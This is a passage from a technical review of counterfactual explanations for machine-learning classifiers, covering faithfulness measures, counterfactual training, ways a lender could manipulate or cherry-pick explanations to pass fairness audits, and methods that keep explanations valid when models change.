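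Methods that don't use energy can also score well on this measure. For the energy-trained ensemble, two such methods, REVISE and the 2017 search, scored 1.39 and 1.71. Altmeyer and colleagues also built a version of ECCCo that minimised the distance to the samples directly. Its counterfactuals were generally very faithful by their measure, but they discarded it because it was slow and had difficulty producing plausible counterfactuals.

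Another problem is that averaging the distances can give a better score to a point the model would almost never produce than to a real sample from the model's distribution. Altmeyer and colleagues average over several examples so that a single outlier can't determine the score. But suppose the model's samples lie evenly around a circle with a radius of 1. The centre is at a distance of 1 from every sample, whereas the average distance from one sample to the others is about 1.27, so the centre gets the better score even though no sample is near it.

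Unfaithfulness scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the counterfactuals. In the test with two clusters and an ordinary network, Altmeyer and colleagues ran both versions of ECCCo without their energy-based terms. The two sets of counterfactuals had the same average distance from the factual (0.62) and the same implausibility (0.07), so they were probably almost identical. Yet unfaithfulness was 0.16 for one version and 0.46 for the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the researchers may have used different samples to evaluate each version.

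On digits, the choice of distance matters a lot. Schut and colleagues' method had an implausibility of 0.303 for the simple network, almost the same as REVISE's 0.301, although its 7 looked adversarial and REVISE's didn't. When Altmeyer and colleagues looked at larger sets of images, they found ECCCo+ much better than REVISE, but its implausibility was slightly higher, at 0.306. They accept that someone has to choose a suitable distance for each type of data, and point out that measures of proximity have the same weakness.

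The measure also requires gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees. One could draw samples using a smooth copy of a tree, like the one FOCUS uses for its search, but those samples would reflect the copy's behavior rather than the original tree's.

### Using counterfactuals to correct the model

A less direct test of faithfulness is whether counterfactuals help to improve a model. If a counterfactual reveals something that the model has learned wrongly, training the model to reject it should help. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, built a training method around this idea:

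1. Pick some training examples and a different target class for each.
2. Run a gradient search for counterfactuals, using the model as it currently stands.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the energy of real examples of the target class and raise the energy of the counterfactuals.
4. Take half-finished counterfactuals, which have changed only slightly, and train the model to give them their original labels.

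The third step addresses the problem with ordinary classifiers, because real examples now affect the energy as well as the probabilities. The fourth step is a form of adversarial training that uses intermediate results from the search.

They compared ECCCo, REVISE and a version of the 2017 search as sources of counterfactuals, leaving out ECCCo's conformal penalty because faithfulness had depended mainly on energy. ECCCo generally reduced implausibility the most. REVISE often reduced it less and was more likely to increase it. This makes sense if REVISE's counterfactuals depend mostly on the generator, because the model then has less to correct.

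With ECCCo, average implausibility fell by about 16% across nine datasets. It fell by about 10% on three of the four real tabular datasets and hardly changed on the fourth, an income dataset with many categories. The trained models were also much more resistant to adversarial attacks, but valid counterfactuals became harder to find. The share of valid counterfactuals fell from 99% to 68% on the income data and from 100% to 72% on data about credit card defaults. The researchers attribute this to the loss of easy but implausible solutions, and suggest searching for longer.

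They also introduced a second measure of implausibility, maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity within the counterfactuals, within the real examples, and between the two groups. It is zero only if both groups have the same distribution, so a cluster at the centre of a circle no longer gets a good score. By this measure, implausibility fell by 25% on average. For digits, though, the original measure improved by 6% while the new one got 70% worse, with a standard error of 218 percentage points. With an error that large, the result can't show whether the digits became more realistic, although the examples in the paper do look better.

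These results are good evidence that ECCCo's counterfactuals contain useful information about a model. However, these results are not fully independent of the earlier ones, because the training adjusts the same energy that ECCCo minimises, and the main evaluation uses ECCCo to generate the final counterfactuals. The improved resistance to attacks is more independent, but it comes partly from the fourth step, which is designed to produce it.

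### Reflecting an image's features across the boundary

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, borrow the idea of faithfulness from the 2023 paper but drop energy and sampling. In their view, an image classifier learns two things: a set of features and the boundaries between classes. The features are the numbers in its last hidden layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats this boundary as a mirror:

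z_k = z − 2k(w · z + b) · w / ‖w‖²

Here z contains the factual's features, and w and b are the target class's weights and bias minus those of the original class. The expression w · z + b is therefore the target's lead over the original class, which is negative for the factual. A k of 0.5 gives the nearest point on the boundary, and a k of 1 gives the reflection, where the two classes have swapped probabilities. (The printed formula divides by the length of w only once, which gives the wrong distance unless that length is 1.)

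For example, suppose z is (0, 1), w is (1, 1) and b is −3. The target's lead is −2, so its probability is 12%. The nearest point on the boundary is (1, 2), where the target's probability is 50%, and the reflection is (2, 3), where it is 88%. With more than two classes, the other classes also affect the probabilities, so a numerical search adjusts the reflection.

These points are activations, and there may be no image that produces them. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train a generator to turn features into images. During training, they pass each generated image back through the fixed classifier and use gradients to bring the resulting features and probabilities close to the intended ones. The last layer contains too little fine detail to rebuild a sharp photograph, so the generator also receives information from earlier layers. After training, it can show the whole transition as k rises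 from 0 to 1.

A generator trained this way can still learn to produce adversarial examples, as happened when Chowdhury and colleagues penalised the pixel distance from the factual in the usual way. They replaced that penalty with one that keeps the ratio of a counterfactual's distances from the factual and from a real target image roughly the same in pixels as in features. For example, if its features are twice as far from the factual's as from the target's, its pixels should be about twice as far too.

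The Mirror-CFE paper measures faithfulness by how closely the generated image's features and probabilities match the intended ones. On average, the probabilities differed from the intended ones by 0.014 for digits, 0.024 for pictures of clothing and 0.015 for blood cells. The paper reports these figures only for Mirror-CFE, because the other methods have no intended features. The figures therefore don't show that Mirror-CFE is more faithful than those methods. The training also penalises nearly the same differences, so the figures mainly show that the generator learned its task.

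An invisible change could score as well on this measure as a visible one if it produced the intended features. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the first counterfactual after the label flips as adversarial in their blood-cell example and in two of their three clothing examples. The changes become easier to see as k approaches 1.

They also blurred the images to remove invisible changes and ran the classifier again. At least 99% of the first counterfactuals kept the target label on all three datasets. But 99% of the blood-cell images from PGD, a standard adversarial attack, also kept it, so blurring doesn't reliably detect adversarial changes in those images.

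Mirror-CFE may be more useful for suggesting why a classifier made a particular mistake. In one example, the classifier had labelled a checked coat as a shirt, and many of the shirts in the dataset have checks. Mirror-CFE removed the pattern as it changed the image towards "coat". This could mean that the classifier associates checks with shirts, or only that the generator has learned to draw plain coats. Adding checks to other coats and rerunning the classifier would help tell which.

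## Can these explanations be manipulated or become invalid?

Suppose a lender's score depends only on the length of the loan, and the lender approves any score of zero or more. The score is positive for short loans, reaches zero at 12 months, falls to −6 at 18 months, then rises slowly and reaches zero again at 36. The lender therefore approves loans of up to 12 months or at least 36. If an applicant asks for 20 months, the nearest approved length is 12, but the score at 20 rises as the loan gets longer, so a gradient search that starts there ends at 36. If the applicant asks for 17 months instead, the same search ends at 12, so a three-month change in the request changes the advice by 24 months.

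The result also depends on the model's weights. If retraining moved the lowest point from 18 to 21 months and left both thresholds unchanged, every decision would stay the same, but the search would now move the 20-month applicant to 12 months. The choice of distance measure also affects the result, as in the earlier two-feature example.

A model's owner can control which counterfactual the search finds by changing the model's gradients at refused inputs, without changing anyone's decision. The resulting counterfactuals are all still valid.

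### Training a model to fool the search

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that could help a dishonest lender pass a fairness audit. In their scenario, an auditor runs a counterfactual search for each refused applicant and measures the distance from the applicant's record to the counterfactual. The model passes if the average distance is similar for men and women. The lender can pass this audit and still offer men much smaller changes than women by adding the same small shift, δ, to each man's record before running the search. In one example, the shift changes a man's age by half a year.

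Training has two stages. The first adjusts the weights θ and the shift δ together to minimise

classification loss + average (f(x + δ) − 1)² + average d(x, x + δ)

Both averages are over the refused members of the favoured group. The middle term pushes their shifted records towards approval, and the last one keeps the shift small. The second stage keeps δ fixed and adjusts only the weights, to minimise

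classification loss + F_δ + (P − F)²

P and F are the average costs that the search returns for the protected and favoured groups, and F_δ is the favoured group's average cost after the shift. Training also requires F_δ to be lower than P. The squared term makes the model look fair to the auditor, and the F_δ term lowers the cost of the hidden advice.

These costs depend on where the search ends, so the lender needs the slope of the returned counterfactual with respect to each weight. Computing it through every step of the search would require the search's internal code. Slack and colleagues avoid this with implicit differentiation. Let G be the formula that the search minimises and A the point where it stops. If the search has settled, A is a stationary point, where the slope of G with respect to x′ is zero. Changing a weight slightly changes that slope, and A has to move until the slope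 is zero again. This gives

∂A/∂θ = −[∂²G/∂x′²]⁻¹ · ∂²G/∂θ∂x′

The first factor is the inverse of G's curvature at A, and the second is how fast the slope there changes with the weight.

For example, let the model be f(x′) = θx′, with a factual of 0 and a target of 1, and let G be 9(θx′ − 1)² + x′². When θ is 1, the search stops at x′ = 0.9, where the curvature of G is 20. Increasing θ raises the slope of G at that point at a rate of 14.4, so the counterfactual moves at a rate of −14.4/20 = −0.72. If θ rises to 1.1, the predicted counterfactual is 0.83, which matches the exact answer to two decimal places.

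The attack worked despite two difficulties. The derivative is only approximate if the search stops before it reaches a stationary point, and the Manhattan distance has a kink, and therefore no slope, wherever a feature is unchanged.

### How well the attack worked

Slack and colleagues trained neural networks on two datasets. One describes US communities with 99 features, and the network predicts whether a community has violent crime. Majority-black communities are the protected group, and the target is a low predicted risk. The table shows the average costs for four versions of the manipulated network, each trained against a different search.

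| Search | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 search | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| 2017 search with a sparser distance | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Prototype search | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

The shift made the favoured group's changes 2.3 to 20.1 times smaller. The manipulated networks were 77.9% to 81.1% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one, so their accuracy would hardly reveal the manipulation. With the 2017 search, the gap between the groups was 3.6 for the ordinary network and only 0.4 for the manipulated one. An auditor would therefore have rated the manipulated network as fairer, although the search returned much larger changes for both groups than it did with the ordinary network.

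The distance to a counterfactual found after the shift is still measured from the original record. So the nearby counterfactuals were already available to the favoured group before the shift, but the ordinary search failed to find them. A search that could prove it had found the nearest counterfactual would not have missed them.

On German credit data, where the search could change only seven features, the shift made the changes required of men about half as large. The manipulation was also less well hidden than the paper suggests. For the prototype search, the paper reports a gap of 0.06 between women and men, but its own averages are 10.5 and 14.0, a gap of 3.5.

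The researchers tested several defences on the crime data. Starting the 2017 search from the average approved record didn't help much, since the shift still made the changes 16.9 times smaller. A random starting point reduced this to 4.3 times, and adding random noise to the record before the search reduced it to 1.2 times. The network trained to manipulate the noisy search was also only 75.3% accurate. Letting the search change fewer features weakened the attack with little effect on accuracy. Using a network with a quarter of the parameters also weakened it, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

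The attack assumes that the lender knows which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues consider this realistic because regulators often publish their tests, but they didn't check whether a network trained against one search also fools another. An auditor could therefore run several searches from several noisy starting points, which takes little extra work. (*The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* studies a different attack, in which someone adds records to the training data to make changes costlier.)

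### Choosing which true explanation to give

A lender can also mislead people without changing the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender, Bob, who refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. But changing her gender to male would also have been enough to get the loan the first time. Bob had stated a preference for explanations that change fewer features, and this one changes only one, but he withheld it to hide the discrimination.

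Bob's explanation was true when he gave it and still true two years later, so checking its validity can't reveal that he cherry-picked it. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking by how the explanation was selected. A provider has a set of models, a set of search methods and a ranking of the results. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't at the top of that ranking.

The practical weakness is that a provider can choose how to rank counterfactuals after seeing them. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The counterfactual with the fewest changes raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. The lender prefers one that keeps her gender but raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and changes her age to 31. This changes three features instead of two, but its rescaled straight-line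 distance is smaller (1.025 against 1.044), so the lender can claim to have ranked by distance all along.

A single hidden counterfactual that ranks better than the one shown, under the stated ranking, is enough to prove cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every candidate. In a test on income data, Hinns and colleagues hid all counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status, and claimed to rank by the number of changed features. Checking the first ten records revealed no cherry-picking, but eight of the first 100 had a better counterfactual that had been hidden.

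Random variation makes detection harder still. The paper tested a version of DiCE that uses random search instead of gradients, comparing runs that could change any feature with runs that couldn't change the sensitive ones, across many random seeds. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it looked better than the unrestricted run. The paper concludes that setting the procedure in advance is a better safeguard than trying to detect cherry-picking later. An auditor who can query the model, rather than only see its explanations, can test cases like Alice's more simply by changing only the gender in each record and seeing which decisions flip.

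### Explanations that expire

A counterfactual can also fail without anyone being dishonest. The applicant from the first section raises her income to £45,000, but the lender has retrained its model and refuses her again. The explanation was true of the old model but not of the new one. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on four such risks: the model changes, an equally good model replaces it, the person doesn't follow the advice exactly, or a slightly different input leads to very different advice.

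Most of the reviewed methods deal with changes to the model. One approach treats each weight as a range instead of a single number and accepts a counterfactual only if it stays valid for all weights in those ranges. In the loan model, income has a weight of 1 and debt a weight of −1.5. If each weight can move by up to 0.05, the lowest score for an applicant with £12,000 of debt is 0.95 × income − 1.55 × 12 − 27, with income in thousands of pounds. This reaches zero at an income of £48,000, which is £3,000 more than the applicant would need without the guarantee.

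For neural networks, RNCE guarantees that an explanation stays valid under every weight change up to a chosen size. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) also derives a guarantee for a given size of change. For random forests, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work by Forel and colleagues that instead guarantees a probability that the explanation stays valid despite the randomness of retraining.

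Retraining can change weights far more than these guarantees cover. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested counterfactuals for neural networks on four datasets, using 200 changed versions of each network. Some versions had slightly altered weights, while others had new training data, new random starting weights or a different architecture. The table shows the average share of initially valid counterfactuals that stayed valid, for tumour records and home-credit applications.

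| Method | Tumours: still valid | Tumours: distance | Credit: still valid | Credit: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 search | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| Nearest training record | 94.8% | 1.55 | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |

The 2017 search stops near the decision boundary, so a small movement of the boundary can invalidate its counterfactuals. APΔS gives a probabilistic guarantee that its counterfactuals will remain valid under small random weight changes. On the tumour data, 94% of them remained valid after such changes, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random start. The small weight changes altered 0.95% of predictions on average, compared with 4.9% for retraining on resampled data.

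RNCE's counterfactuals survived retraining well, but Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that its guarantee, which covers only weight changes of up to 0.005, doesn't explain this. The counterfactuals probably survived because they lay well inside the target region. RobX looks for such places directly by testing random points around a candidate and, if their scores are too low or too varied, moving the candidate towards a more stable training record. It has no guarantee for arbitrary retraining, but it was the most reliable method in the benchmark. On the credit data, its changes were more than twice as large as those of the 2017 search.

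### Equally good models

Several models can fit the same data almost equally well and still disagree about an applicant. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for a counterfactual that all of them would approve. They include every model whose training loss is within ε of the best one, and approximate this set by an ellipsoid around the best weights. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to x′ is

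θ · x′ − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

H is the curvature of the training loss. It is large for weights the data determine precisely and small for weights that could change a lot without hurting the fit.

Suppose two features both have a weight of 1, with curvatures of 100 and 4, and ε is 0.02. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) both score 2 on the best model. Their lowest scores are 1.96 and 1.8, respectively, so advice based on the first feature is safer.

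ElliCE searches for the nearest x′ whose lowest score across the models in the ellipsoid still reaches the threshold. This guarantees validity for every model in the ellipsoid, but not for every equally good model outside it. For linear models, Turbal and colleagues also prove that the counterfactual is unique and that, when the input changes, the counterfactual moves no farther than the input does. For neural networks, they fix every layer except the last, and only the validity guarantee carries over to the original inputs. On diabetes data, 98% of ElliCE's counterfactuals were valid for every retrained network in the test, compared with 86% for ROAR, an earlier method that optimises against the worst small weight change. ElliCE's changes were about 16% larger than ROAR's.

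### Following the advice inexactly

Even if the model stays the same, an applicant who aims for £45,000 may reach only £44,500. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) found that small random deviations made counterfactuals from standard methods, including the 2017 search and DiCE, fail up to 50% of the time on average, with a worst rate of 61%.

Its own method lets the user choose an acceptable failure rate and adds a penalty to the search when the estimated rate exceeds that rate. For a linear model with bell-curve noise, the failure rate has an exact formula. If the applicant's final income varies around her goal with a standard deviation of £2,000, aiming for £45,000 fails half the time. To reduce this to 10%, she has to aim 1.28 standard deviations higher, at about £47,600. For neural networks, the search relies on an approximation, so the chosen rate isn't guaranteed.

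### Similar people, different advice

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, measure instability by adding noise to an input and comparing the old counterfactual with the new one. For a linear classifier with d features and noise with a variance of 1 in each, the average squared distance between the nearest counterfactuals for the original and noisy inputs is d − 1. The noise moves the input by an average squared distance of d, so the counterfactual changes slightly less than the input.

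In the loan-length model, the nearest approved length jumps from 12 to 36 months when the requested length passes 24, so even an exact search gives unstable advice. Smoothing out the jump doesn't fix this. Suppose applicants can change the length by at most 16 months. Refused applicants who ask for less than 20 months can only get approval by going down to 12, and those who ask for more than 28 can only get it by going up to 36. If the recommended change varied smoothly between these groups, it would be zero for some length in between, so some refused applicants would be told to change nothing.

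Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove a general conflict between useful advice and stability. Under mild conditions, there is always some continuous model for which no method that gives a single explanation can both point everyone towards a change that works and vary smoothly with the input. The two goals do not conflict if the approved region is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. When they do conflict, Fokkema et al. put useful advice ahead of stability.

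They also suggest giving several options, as Leofante and Potyka do in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023). An applicant near 24 months would then be told about both 12 and 36 months. Under certain assumptions, their method guarantees that the sets for similar inputs contain similar counterfactuals. The full guarantee can require infinitely many counterfactuals, so in practice the method returns a small, varied selection that approximates it.

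### Can stability hide an unstable model?

*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) points out that an explanation method can be perfectly stable by giving every input the same answer, even a wrong one. It adds that similar inputs may get different counterfactuals because the classifier's boundary is irregular. Making the counterfactuals agree would then hide a fault in the classifier. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) similarly argues that instability can be either a failure or a desirable result of describing the model faithfully.

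Averaging is an especially risky way to make explanations stable. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that averaging over a region can greatly reduce faithfulness, although it cites a proof that smoothing helps under some assumptions. In the loan-length example, averaging 12 and 36 months gives 24 months, which the lender refuses.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones. This is reasonable when the instability comes from the search for counterfactuals. To check this, one can rerun the search for each applicant from many starting points and keep the nearest valid result. If similar applicants then get similar advice, the original search caused the instability. If their advice still differs sharply, and an exact search confirms the difference, the model itself treats similar people differently, and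 the explanation should show it.

A counterfactual designed to stay valid under future models can also mislead, by overstating what the current model requires. If the current model requires an income of £45,000, then £48,000 is safer advice but more than the applicant needs today. A lender could give both figures and explain that the lower one is what the current model requires, while the higher one allows for changes to the model.
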